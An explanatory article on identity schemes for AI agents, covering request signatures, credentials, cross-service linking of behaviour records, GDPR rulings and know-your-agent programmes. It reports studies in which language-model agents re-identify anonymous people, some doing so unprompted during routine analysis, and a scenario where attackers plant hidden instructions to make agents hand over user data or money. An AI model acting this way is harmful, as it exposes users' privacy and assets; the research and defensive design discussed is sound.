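# Identity Schemes for AI Agents and the Privacy Risks of Linking Identity to Behaviour Records

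## What an agent identity scheme is and why people want one

An AI agent is an AI system that uses outside services to carry out tasks such as sending email, filling in forms, booking appointments and buying goods. An agent identity scheme is a set of rules and technical tools for telling agents apart and, where somebody has good reason to know, tracing an agent to the person or company it acts for. Governments, standards writers and companies are building these schemes, and have borrowed much of the design from two older systems, banks' customer checks and domain name registration. But an identifier that lets a victim find someone responsible can also link together everything an agent does, including the many errands it runs for a person.

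Agents of this kind reached ordinary consumers in the second half of 2026, with Meta launching Muse in September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that opens a browser, fills in forms and negotiates bills for its user, and that asks for approval before it sends an email or buys anything. Users can connect it to Google Workspace, OpenTable and Apple Health, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*, which can give one agent access to a person's email, restaurant bookings and health data. OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, opened to subscribers on the $20-a-month plan in December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists jobs such as watching several websites for an apartment within budget and, once the user approves, claiming a refund on a television that has since dropped in price. Dots also retain information, and a user who wants to clear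 it has to delete the whole Dot, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

Suppose that in one week, Ana's agent books her an appointment at a clinic, answers a recruiter about a job she has not mentioned to her employer, and asks a landlord about a flat. Ana is the principal, the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that a court can hold responsible. The company that runs the agent for her is the deployer. The clinic, the recruiter and the landlord are services, which here means anyone who deals with an agent and may ask for its ID. Standards documents call them relying parties.

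The issuer is the body that gives an agent its proof of identity. It could be a government, a bank or a specialist firm, but the early proposals gave the job to the deployer. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a summary of a 2024 paper, Chan explained that this was because the deployer already has access to nearly all of an agent's inputs and outputs. Chan admitted that the proposal works much less well for people who run agents on their own hardware and so have no deployer.

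### What an ID contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an ID as a container for an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance of an AI system, roughly one user's chat session. An attribute is any information about that instance, such as the deployer's name, published test results for the underlying system, past incidents, or the IDs of other agents it has created. The scheme is modelled on aircraft tail numbers. A tail number means little by itself, but an inspector can use it to find that plane's maintenance history.

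Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest a set of attributes for a first version, and the user's name is not among them. They would attach a user identifier only where the stakes are high, for instance when a company's AI system controls critical infrastructure.

Their notion of an instance fits a chatbot of 2024 better than it fits a Dot. The working definition leaves out memory, and an agent that runs for months will collect under one identifier information that separate chat sessions would have spread over many. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) also distinguishes four things a scheme could identify: the trained model, the agent as someone has configured it, the running process, and the authority a person has delegated. Ana shares the trained model with millions of people, but the configuration is hers. The process may last a few minutes, and the authority is whatever she agreed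 to.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, pulled apart three functions that the word "ID" tends to run together:

- Identity binding establishes who a person or company is and then links that legal identity to an agent or to its actions.
- Certification covers making, checking and withdrawing claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or whether it deletes confidential information afterwards.
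- An agent ID identifies the instance and can carry the results of the other two.

A scheme can supply any of these alone. The clinic might accept an agent certified to handle health data carefully and never learn whose agent it is. A scheme can also bind an agent to a person's identity without publishing that identity. An intermediary can hold Ana's name and release it only for legal action, or the clinic can learn only that some real person is accountable for the agent.

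### How a service checks a credential

Any person or program can claim any name. *How to Count AIs (2026)*, a paper on liability, describes a hypothetical network break-in where the logs show an agent calling itself a particular build of Claude, Anthropic's model. That label alone wouldn't establish that Anthropic sent the agent. Digital signatures exist to deal with this problem.

Suppose Ana's deployer holds two linked numbers: a private key *sk*, which it keeps secret, and a public key *pk*, which it posts at a known address on its own website. The agent requests the clinic's list of free appointments. The deployer's software computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*), where *m* is the request, and sends *m* and *s* to the clinic with the address of the public key. The clinic's server fetches *pk* and computes Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*). The result is "true" only if the holder of *sk* signed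 exactly that request, so it is "false" if someone altered the request on the way or signed it with a different key. If the result is "true", the clinic knows which company the request came from and can send back the list.

OpenAI already does this for one of its products. Each request from its cloud browser carries a signature and names chatgpt.com, where OpenAI publishes keys that websites can use to verify the request's origin, according to its *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. The programmer Simon Willison captured an earlier example from ChatGPT's agent in August 2025. The signature covered the site's address, the page requested, the type of request and the name chatgpt.com. It expired after an hour and included a random string for one-time use, which makes it hard for an eavesdropper to resend the request.

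The method is still being standardised. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes it in a September draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Companies also use the method inconsistently. In May, Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reported that Google signed only some of its agents' requests and advised sites to keep relying on older checks, such as internet addresses. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Meta began signing a few of Muse's requests around 12 October without announcing it.

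A signature of this sort identifies the deployer, so it would look much the same for Ana's agent as for her neighbour's. To learn more, the clinic needs a credential, which is a signed statement about the agent or its principal. Credentials use the same signature mathematics. An issuer signs the statement "this agent acts for an adult whose identity we have checked", the agent presents it, and the clinic verifies it with the issuer's public key.

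Chan and colleagues list three ways to cheat an identity scheme. An attacker can alter an ID in transit, forge one in an issuer's name, or attach someone else's genuine ID to their own agent. The issuer's signature on the ID exposes alteration and forgery, but a stolen copy would still pass. The ID therefore has to be tied to the agent presenting it, for example by naming a key that the agent must use to sign its requests.

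Even a perfect check cannot show that what the issuer signed is true. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential cannot guarantee how an agent will behave, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. The clinic must also decide how to treat a verified agent. *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*, from the web-traffic company Akamai, describes a system in which the site owner still chooses whether to admit, delay, challenge or block an agent with a valid signature.

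### Three links that are easy to confuse

When people ask for agents to be "identifiable" they may have any of three connections in mind.

One link runs from an action to the agent that took it, such as from a booking to the agent that made it. Tracing this link requires logs and sufficiently fine-grained identifiers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* calls for IDs that distinguish individual instances as well as types of agent, so that investigators can tell apart the actions of otherwise identical agents. If Ana's agent hands part of a job to a helper and the clinic ends up with two bookings, somebody should be able to find out which agent made the second.

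Another link connects an agent to its principal, for example by showing that the agent acts for Ana. Current signatures mostly don't show whom an agent acts for. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells an example from the network company Cloudflare, in which a human assistant called Ezra runs errands for four clients. A shop cannot prove which client authorised a disputed purchase, because it dealt only with Ezra. A bank that catches one client guessing passwords can only ban Ezra, so the other three lose access too. Vendors sell "Know Your Agent" checks meant to fill this gap.

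Someone with a complaint needs a link from the harmful act to the agent and another from the agent to a person who can pay or be made to stop. *How to Count AIs* calls the combination "thin identity" and argues that a court cannot consider whether a person was negligent until both links are established.

The remaining link connects one service's record to another's, showing that the agent that wrote to the recruiter also booked at the clinic. A landlord with a grievance about Friday's viewing doesn't need this link. Yet if Ana's agent shows the same identifier everywhere, the three services can make the link by comparing their records, and so can anyone who obtains their logs. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents (2026)*, which sets out a design for a national identity layer in China, accepts that services can build such a profile of an agent, and that the content of its errands may then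 reveal who the principal is. Most of the privacy risk in agent IDs comes from this linking. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, has the same worry, and her examples are close to Ana's: a medical condition, a search for affordable housing, a new contract that current clients should not hear about.

Some people do want the link between services. Chan and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, criticise existing login tokens because they work at only one service and so can't connect an agent's activity across several. Connecting that activity would help to catch an agent that harms many services at once. That is a real use, but it doesn't require the services to match their records with each other. The clinic and the landlord could each complain to the deployer under a different identifier, and the deployer, knowing that both identifiers belong to Ana's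 agent, could put the complaints together. This does leave a great deal up to the deployer.

### What people want IDs for

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists three uses for IDs: letting others verify whom they are dealing with, attributing actions afterwards, and supporting intervention when a system malfunctions or does harm. The 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues remains more useful for judging whether IDs serve these purposes well, because it works through three hypothetical cases and explains what people could do in each case without IDs.

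In the case about blocking a faulty agent, an agent that collects recommendations from many websites starts spamming forums and overloading servers, and its user doesn't notice. Each service has the agent's ID, so it blocks the agent and notifies the deployer. After receiving several complaints about the same ID, the deployer investigates and can shut the agent down. Without IDs, a service could cancel the agent's access token and block its internet address, but the agent could carry on at services it had not yet disrupted. Services could also warn the user. Chan and colleagues present the ID as a backup for users who are careless or have too many agents to watch, and they acknowledge that deployers might not respond to complaints.

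In the certification case, a user is about to exchange sensitive information with someone else's agent. She wants to know that nobody has planted hidden instructions in the text it has read, an attack called prompt injection. A trusted third party inspects the agent's history and adds a certificate to its ID. The third party could send the certificate straight to her instead, but it would still need some identifier to show which agent it had inspected. This is the strongest of the three arguments for an identifier, but it has a drawback, since the inspector may see the agent's entire history.

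The last case is about finding the person responsible. A user directs an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents, possibly with different deployers, to make them. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its call records. When victims complain, police follow the IDs back to the original agent and, with the deployers' help, to the user. Police could also trace internet addresses through internet providers, so Chan and colleagues conclude that the ID might save time here but wouldn't make anything newly possible. Scammers can also avoid IDs by choosing a deployer that doesn't issue them or by running the agents themselves. As a possible solution, Chan and colleagues suggest that the telephone company require an ID before it connects any agent.

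In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues give a further purpose, which is to prevent Sybil attacks, where someone gains influence by creating many false identities. They cite a fraudster who took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it. An agent ID alone would not have stopped him, since each of a thousand agents can have its own valid ID. A limit on how many accounts each real person may have would have made the fraud harder, and a service can enforce such a limit without learning anyone's name.

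In 2024, Chan and colleagues cautiously recommended limited experimentation with agent IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people. They held that services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a cap on how many requests they can make. It isn't clear how long services would stay that open. In the same paper, they suggested that governments could oblige banks to ask for IDs on large transactions, and warned that agents without IDs may become severely disadvantaged if those with IDs prefer to deal with one another. A designer who wants agents without IDs to keep their access would have to write it into the rules and defend it.

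Some of these purposes don't require identifying the agent. In December 2026, Flanagan distinguished the reasons for wanting to identify an agent (settling liability, serving agents more efficiently, security, and protecting a business model) and observed that they call for very different information: "You may not even need to identify it." To offer agents a simpler page, a site only has to know that the visitor is an agent. To check whether an agent may make a booking, the site needs proof of authority, but the proof need not name the person who granted that authority.

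According to Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, Amazon's core complaint against the AI company Perplexity is that Perplexity's Comet presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Labelling Comet as an agent would answer that complaint without attaching a number to any particular user.

Some agents will never carry a label, because they work inside the customer's own browser and look just like the customer. For these, Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, recommends limiting the action with a spending cap, a fresh request for confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These limits work whether a person or an agent is clicking. They would do little to find a scammer, but they would address a fair part of the clinic's and the landlord's concerns.

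### The decisions a designer has to take

Where an ID seems worth having, the order of decisions matters because early decisions limit later ones. For instance, an issuer that never collects Ana's name cannot be forced to hand it over.

1. What could someone learn about Ana by joining the records of her agent's errands, and does the errand in question justify that risk?
2. How thoroughly should an issuer check Ana before it vouches for her agent?
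3. Who keeps the register, meaning the list of identities, and who enrols agents in it?
4. Should the agent show one identifier to the clinic, the recruiter and the landlord, or a different one to each?
5. Who rates the agent's conduct, and who may block it or revoke its credential, if the issuer is not to hold all of those powers?
6. Who stores the behaviour records, the accounts of what the agent did, with whom and when, and for how long?
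7. Who may open those records and learn that the agent was Ana's, and on what conditions?

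## What a record of an agent's actions reveals about its user

Suppose Ana's agent shows the same identifier, a7f3, to everyone it deals with. By Friday, three services have each logged one errand, and so far only the landlord has Ana's name.

| Service | Identifier | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | a7f3 | Monday: reserved an early fertility appointment, patient's name to follow |
| Recruiter | a7f3 | Tuesday: asked about a post for a hospital pharmacist |
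| Landlord | a7f3 | Friday: booked a viewing, giving Ana's full name and phone number |

Anyone who holds two of these logs can match their rows on the identifier column. Database programmers call this a join, and the shared column a join key. Adding the landlord's row links Ana's name to the other two, although she never gave it to the recruiter. The join also covers earlier records, so signing a lease can link her name to a year of errands logged without it. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) describes an identifier reused across services as a persistent join key, and lists "breach aggregators", who combine leaked databases, among the people likely to exploit it.

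Chan and colleagues compared agent identifiers to cookies in 2024. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a browser and reads back later, and a tracking company with code on many sites can use one to follow a browser between them. An identifier that an agent shows to every service allows the same tracking without such a company, because every service already has the same string. Ana can clear her cookies and come back as a new visitor, but whether she can reset her agent's identifier depends on the scheme. Some designers want it to be permanent.

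Some of this exposure results from the scheme's purpose. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes how an agent can prove its identity once per session, with each request, or with every message. More frequent proof makes it easier to show which agent did what, but it also leaves each service with a longer record under one identifier.

### How few facts single out one person

Leaving out the name helps less than one might expect. Ana lives in a city of a million people. Suppose that one person in 1,000 there is a hospital pharmacist, one in 1,000 attends that clinic's fertility unit, and one in 1,000 is looking for a flat in that district. If *N* people live in the city and each fact is true of a share *p* of them, the number who fit *k* facts by chance is, on average, *N* × *p*^*k*:

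- One fact: 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000 people.
- Two facts: 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 person.
- Three facts: 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.001 people.

After two facts, an investigator should expect to find Ana and about one stranger who matches by chance. About 37% of the time, no stranger will match. After three facts, the chance that even one stranger matches is about one in a thousand. In a bigger population, identifying Ana takes only slightly more facts. In a country of 100 million, the expected number of matching strangers is 100 after two facts and 0.1 after three.

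Without a shared identifier, each service has one of the facts, and Ana could be any of a thousand people. Joining the logs takes an investigator from the first line of the list to the third.

The multiplication is correct only if the facts are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't change the probability of the others, and often they aren't. Suppose a new hospital has opened in the district and one in ten of the city's hospital pharmacists now wants to live there. The job and the flat search then leave 100 candidates instead of one, and the fertility appointment, if it is independent of both, reduces the expected number to 0.1 instead of 0.001. The correct calculation multiplies by the share of people with the second fact *among those who have the first*. Some facts therefore add almost nothing, such as a pharmacy's record of fertility drugs when the clinic's log has already been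 seen. Other pairs of facts occur together less often than multiplication predicts, so they narrow the field faster.

Even when only one person matches the facts in a record, an investigator still needs a source that links those facts to a name, such as a hospital's staff page or a social media profile.

### What re-identification experiments have found

In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues measured how easily a few points from a person's phone records can single that person out. They took fifteen months of records from 1.5 million people, picked a few random points from one person's trace, each an approximate place and an hour, and counted how many traces contained all of them. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a forerunner of its own work. In 2015, de Montjoye and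 colleagues repeated the test on three months of card payments by 1.1 million people and found that four purchases, each known only by shop and day, singled out 90%.

An agent's log has much the same form, a list of services and times. But these experiments measured how unique the traces were and did not identify anyone. Matching a unique trace to a person used to take a specialist, a purpose-built algorithm and a lot of manual checking, which protected most people most of the time.

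Language models have made that work easier. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reran a famous attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They gave an AI agent a pool of 1,000 anonymous users and a fragment of one user's history, with half the ratings shifted by a star and the dates moved by up to three weeks. Given two films, an agent running GPT-5 found the right user 79% of the time, against 56% to 60% for the original hand-built method. Given eight films, it reached 99%. Claude 4.5 reached 53% with two films, so the result depended a lot on the model, and stronger models have come out since.

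The pool in that test was small and always contained the answer, whereas a search of the open web has no such pool. Ko and colleagues gave a web-connected agent 40 search histories from a set that AOL released in 2006, after excluding those in which people had typed their own names. For ten of the histories, the agent named a person whom the researchers could confirm from public records. They had chosen histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs and interests, so the one-in-four rate does not apply to the average person, but it is a fair warning for someone whose agent returns to the same clinic every month.

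Lermen and colleagues ran a larger test with 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent to identify each user. The agent named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. They also built a pipeline to match accounts in bulk. When only 1% of its guesses were allowed to be wrong, it linked 45% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for the best older method. The pipeline found only 2.8% of the matches on a harder task, linking the same person's accounts across film forums on Reddit.

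Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the first group is biased, because people who once linked their real names probably weren't trying very hard to hide. They argue that the rate of false accusations should still apply to real targets, even though the success rate may not. That seems to me only partly right for agent logs, which none of these experiments used.

An agent's log of errands contains less free writing than a forum account, so it has fewer clues to the user's writing style and opinions, but it records exact times and places.

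Identification can also happen when nobody asks for it. Ko and colleagues built pairs of ten-record tables with exactly one person in both. They asked models for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases and GPT-5 in up to 25%. An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's average from 77% to 7%, with little effect on the analysis. A landlord's office that asks only for statistics on its enquiries could therefore receive an analysis that links Ana's name to a recruiter's log.

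### What agents' records add to a browsing history

An agent's record may include the user's instructions, which give reasons that an observer of a browsing history would have to guess. A browsing history would show that Ana looked at flats. Her agent's record may also show that she wanted one under €1,100, within reach of the clinic and available before her new job starts, and that she wanted no calls made to her office. Flanagan gives a similar example, in which the bare record shows visits to several airline sites, while the traveller had asked for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

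The limits on an agent's authority are also commercially sensitive. Suppose a credential proves to the landlord that the agent may commit Ana to rent of up to €1,100. The landlord then learns the most she will pay. A credential confirming only that the agent could accept the advertised rent would have been enough.

Conversations with the agent reveal still more about the user. Ko and colleagues point out that a search for "knee pain" reveals little, but an assistant asks how the injury happened, and the user answers with a place, a date and a sport. They tested this on ChatGPT logs from their own research group, after masking names, email addresses and file paths. An agent given 30 privacy-relevant conversations correctly named a member of a group of at most twelve in one case. Most of the other conversations only narrowed the search to a broad group.

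An observer can learn a good deal about an agent's user without seeing the content of the agent's traffic. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that people run on their own machines to research a question on the web. They assumed an observer, such as an internet provider, who can see which sites the agent contacts, when, and how much data passes, but can't read the pages. Such an agent typically contacts 70 to 140 sites in a burst to research one question, which makes its traffic easy to tell from a person's.

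The researchers showed a language model five examples of site lists paired with the questions that led to them, then asked it to reconstruct other questions from their site lists alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reconstructions scored 0.77 for the purpose of the question, 0.74 for the kind of source it called for and 0.52 for its exact subject. So the observer would probably learn that Ana wanted medical advice, but would be less likely to learn what the advice was about.

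To test how well the attack inferred personal traits, Jeong and colleagues invented 35 people with 32 traits each and simulated a week of questions for each person. After three sessions, the attack scored above 0.7 on six to ten traits for most of them. After seven sessions, it did so on twelve to fourteen traits, and on as many as 19. This improvement matters for lasting identifiers because they let a service connect sessions that it would otherwise see separately. The highest scores may overstate the attack's ability. It scored 0.98 on health insurance and 0.90 on veteran status, but most American adults have insurance and are not veterans, so a guesser who knew nothing about the person would also do well. The researchers had also written some traits into the questions.

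This leak occurs even without an agent ID, and a better ID scheme would not prevent it. It mainly affects people who run their own agents, often for privacy. If Ana's agent instead runs on her deployer's servers, her internet provider sees only a connection to the deployer, and the deployer sees everything else.

The record of an agent's actions can also give a false picture of its user. Jeong and colleagues found that many of the sites their agents visited added almost nothing to the final answer. A profile of Ana built from such a record would include interests she doesn't have, inferred from sites her agent didn't need to visit.

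### What people could do with the records

In their work on agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues describe how attackers could use a leaked log of activity tied to agent IDs. The log would show which agents handle money or valuable information, and which sites each of them visits often. An attacker could plant hidden instructions on one of those sites and wait for the agent to visit. If the attack worked, the agent might hand over its user's data or transfer the user's money, without the attacker ever having to contact the user.

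In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a stolen or forged ID to send spam or break into systems, leaving the ID's innocent owner to prove that the scheme had failed. They recommend that investigators never treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

Services could also use the records to rank people. If a pattern of activity correlates with fraud, a service has a reason to attach more user information to IDs and to refuse agents whose users fit the pattern. A person could then lose access because of a trait that correlates with fraud but doesn't contribute to it. Chan and colleagues compare this to abusive-language detection software, which can be biased against African American English. They add that even a trait that does contribute to fraud may be an unjust reason to turn someone away.

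A shop that recognises a7f3 and knows what has influenced it before can also steer the agent, by tailoring the text it shows so that the agent recommends the shop's product to Ana. Chan and colleagues expect political actors to try to influence votes in the same way, and governments to try enforcing rules on particular agents. Ana may never see the text that influenced her agent, so steering is harder to notice than an advertisement.

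Reduced anonymity can do harm before anyone misuses a record. Chan and colleagues mention threats to personal safety, fewer whistleblowers and less willingness to voice new ideas. They argue for all these harms by analogy with cookies, content filters and earlier disputes over online anonymity, and report no measured cases involving agent IDs. An attack on a known target looks the most likely of the harms, since it needs only a leak and a technique that attackers already use. Steering users at scale would need services to recognise agents over long periods, and whether they can depends on the identifier a designer chooses.

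### Do agents warrant pseudonymity?

A pseudonym is a stable name that doesn't reveal who is behind it. In *Agent Identity Registry System*, a draft proposal for a worldwide register of agents, Drake (2026) argues that agents have no claim to a different pseudonym on each service. People deserve pseudonymity because of their autonomy, their dignity and their freedom to speak without fear, and Drake holds that this case "does not transfer to non-human actors". His register would therefore give each agent a long-lived identifier that services everywhere can recognise. In his view, that lets anyone harmed by an agent gather evidence against it, and stops a badly behaved agent from starting again with a clean record.

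This argument is persuasive for some agents. An airline's customer service agent talks to a million passengers, so a lasting public identifier for it reveals very little about any of them. If the agent misleads people, they benefit from being able to compare their experiences. Drake also allows for agents with no human operator, and identifying an agent exposes no one if there is no person behind it.

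Ana's agent is different because a record of its actions can reveal things about her. A car has no dignity either, but a record of everywhere it has been is a record of its driver's life. Drake argues that because an agent has no interest in privacy, identifying it takes no privacy from anyone. That conclusion holds only if the identifier doesn't lead to a person, and a personal agent's identifier does, as the joins and arithmetic above show. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* likewise argues that individuals and small businesses have a real stake in keeping their legal identity from every platform their agents use.

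Drake could answer that Ana can still run sensitive errands herself, under any name she likes. That answer works while agents are a convenience, but it works badly for the person in Flanagan's account who uses an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. It would also work less well for everyone if services came to expect people to use agents.

Drake's draft does let an agent prove how trustworthy its hardware is without showing its identifier, and it says services "SHOULD NOT" demand the identifier when that proof is enough. In standards language this is a recommendation that a service can depart from, so Ana's protection would depend on the clinic, the recruiter and the landlord choosing not to ask. The draft also bars the company that enrols an agent from tracking the agent's activity, but that rule doesn't stop services from comparing their own logs.

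Whether an agent should have a permanent public identifier depends on how many people it serves. Such an identifier suits an agent that serves the public on a company's behalf. For an agent that serves one person, a designer should start from the privacy that person would have had when acting alone, and require a reason to reduce it.

### When an agent's identifier is personal data

A similar question arises in European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and its definition expressly mentions identification numbers and online identifiers. The GDPR will usually not cover an identifier for a company's public-facing agent. a7f3 is harder to classify because some of the firms holding it can identify Ana and others perhaps cannot.

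In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the sharing of pseudonymised data in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and passed them under code numbers to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the key. The Court ruled that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for the recipient, according to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025). Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that this depends largely on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The Court also ruled that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data.

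Applied to Ana, the ruling gives different answers for different holders:

- For the deployer, a7f3 is personal data, because the deployer knows whose account it belongs to. It must tell Ana who will receive her data, even if some recipients could never identify her.
- For the landlord, it is personal data because the name is in the same row.
- For the recruiter, it depends on what the recruiter could reasonably find out.

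The identifier may still be personal data for the recruiter. In *Breyer*, an earlier case, the Court held that a visitor's changing internet address can be personal data for a website that has a legal way to obtain the internet provider's records. By the same reasoning, a scheme that gives services a lawful way to obtain a principal's name may make the identifier personal data for those services. Cost also matters, because the test concerns means that someone is reasonably likely to use. If an AI agent can attempt identification for a few dollars, a recruiter will find it harder to argue that identification is unrealistic.

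The GDPR's wording may change. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that keeps the definition of personal data and adds an Article 25a on pseudonyms. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) interprets this position as reflecting the Court's ruling and draft guidelines from Europe's data protection regulators. By contrast, the campaign group noyb argues that user IDs and tracking IDs would regularly fall outside the GDPR and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data was personal, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

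Under both readings, the same string can be personal data for one firm but not for another. They differ on how often a firm could claim the exemption, and an agent identifier is the kind of string affected. Talks with the European Parliament will start only once Parliament has settled its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the Court's test applies for now. Under that test, a data broker that bought only the recruiter's log might be exempt, but one that bought all three logs would not be, because the landlord's log contains Ana's name.

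## Checking who stands behind an agent: what is taken from know-your-customer rules

Banks must find out who their customers are, watch how they use their accounts and keep records of both. These know-your-customer (KYC) rules exist largely to make money laundering harder. Companies that sell identity checks for agents have adapted the name to Know Your Agent (KYA) and copied parts of the procedure. Which parts they copy matters to Ana, because some steps establish who she is and others track what she does.

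According to the consultancy KPMG, US banks must still run a risk-based programme against money laundering, identify their customers and comply with sanctions when AI agents are involved. But an issuer of agent IDs doesn't have to be a bank, so the designer of an ID scheme has more choice over which of these rules to adopt.

### The steps of a bank's check

When Ana opens a bank account, the procedure runs roughly like this:

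1. Identify the customer. The bank asks who she is.
2. Verify the answer. It compares what she said with evidence such as a passport.
3. Find the beneficial owner. If the customer is a company, the bank looks for the people who ultimately own or control it.
4. Grade the risk. A pharmacist with a salary gets less scrutiny than a company that moves large sums between countries.
5. Monitor activity. The bank looks for transactions that don't fit what it knows about her.
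6. Report suspicion to the state.
7. Keep records of the checks and the transactions.

A bank can finish the first three steps before Ana spends any money. Monitoring and reporting continue for as long as she has the account.

### What four agent schemes copy

KYAPay is a format for a short-lived credential, or token, that an agent shows to a website. The November draft that describes it, *KYAPay Token* (Agarwal and Jones, 2026), has no formal standing as a standard yet. An issuer checks the person or business behind the agent, then signs a token with separate entries for the principal, the agent and the deployer ("agent platform" in the draft).

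*Using KYAPay Tokens* (Agarwal, Jones and Thumma, 2026), an earlier guide for services, lets the issuer choose how thoroughly to check identity. An issuer can start with something as light as an email check and do more when a service demands it. The token can list the methods used. For bank-style screening, *Anti-Money Laundering Methods Values* (Agarwal, Jones and Ali, 2026) defines five codes, which cover the rules of the US Treasury's sanctions office, sanctions lists generally, other watchlists, politically exposed persons (roughly, senior officials and their associates) and bad press. There is no code for monitoring transactions or for reporting anyone to the state.

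KYA-OS is an open specification that the identity-checking company Vouched gave to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry standards group, in March 2026. In *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, Keisner and Hobbs compare it to a power of attorney. The agent has to prove its own identity, its user's identity and the permission the user gave it. A service can check all three immediately, even if it has never dealt with the agent before. The service remains responsible for monitoring and for defending against abuse.

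Vouched's *KYA-OS Server* accepts both weak and strong proof of a user's identity, from a username and password to a verified government ID. A clinic that is told only that an agent "uses KYA-OS" therefore knows little about how well anyone checked Ana's identity.

AG9, from the company VeryAI, uses palm scans to link an agent to its owner, as Biometric Update's *VeryAI leverages palm biometrics to bind AI agents to users* explains. Ana would scan a code for her agent, review what it may do and scan her palm to confirm. Platforms can then check with AG9, in under two seconds, whether a verified human owns the agent. If the agent tries to make a payment or publish something, the platform contacts AG9 again and Ana approves with another palm scan.

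Visa's Intelligent Commerce programme checks both the company behind an agent and the cardholder. According to Visa's developer documentation, a company that wants its agents to pay with Visa cards supplies its legal name, website, location and contact address, along with a business number or details of its payment bank. It must also join Visa's agent registry. The cardholder goes through a separate check, for instance with a code sent by text message or through her bank's app, and normally sets up a passkey, a login key tied to her device.

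| Step | KYAPay | KYA-OS | AG9 | Visa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Principal, platform and agent | User and agent | User and agent | Agent company and cardholder |
| Verify | Email check or more | Password up to government ID | Palm scan | Business details; code or bank app |
| Find the owner | Business checks, but no owner field in the token | None described | None described | No owner field in the onboarding request |
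| Grade the risk | Service decides, using the methods listed | Service decides | Extra scan for sensitive acts | Banks apply adapted rules |
| Monitor | Services, which may report abuse to the issuer | Services | AG9 receives queries and approval requests | Visa checks each agent purchase |
| Report to the state | Depends on local law | None described | None described | Banks keep their own duties |
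| Keep records | Every check and every token | Audit trail at the top level | None described | Agent companies log some cardholder checks |

All four schemes copy the first two steps. They give much less attention to the beneficial owner, which is a gap if the principal is a shell company. A valid business number shows that a company exists, but a victim may still find nobody behind it who can pay.

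### Why copying a bank can copy its surveillance

A bank can monitor Ana because her money passes through it. The bank therefore has both her identity and a record of her behaviour, and KYC rules rely on it having both. An issuer of agent IDs doesn't automatically have both. It could check Ana's passport, sign a credential and receive no further information, so it would know who she is but not what her agent does for her.

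To copy a bank's monitoring as well, the issuer would need a feed of what her agent does at the clinic, the recruiter and the landlord. A bank's feed consists of payments, while this one would also include enquiries and appointments where no money changes hands. The main lesson for a designer is that an issuer can copy the early steps of KYC without such a feed.

Of the four programmes, Visa's is the most like a bank's. *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce* (Lobo, 2025) describes a "Know Your Agent" process for vetting agent companies and a network that checks each agent's purchase in real time against limits set by the user, such as an instruction to buy certain shoes for no more than $100. To enforce that limit, Visa has to receive the instruction as well as the payment, so it learns what Ana was prepared to pay. Through the same programme, Visa also offers agent companies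 "personalization insights", which go beyond stopping fraud.

Card networks saw people's purchases long before people had agents, and they need some of this data to settle disputes. Linking identity to behaviour records is therefore easier to defend for payments than it would be for everything else an agent does.

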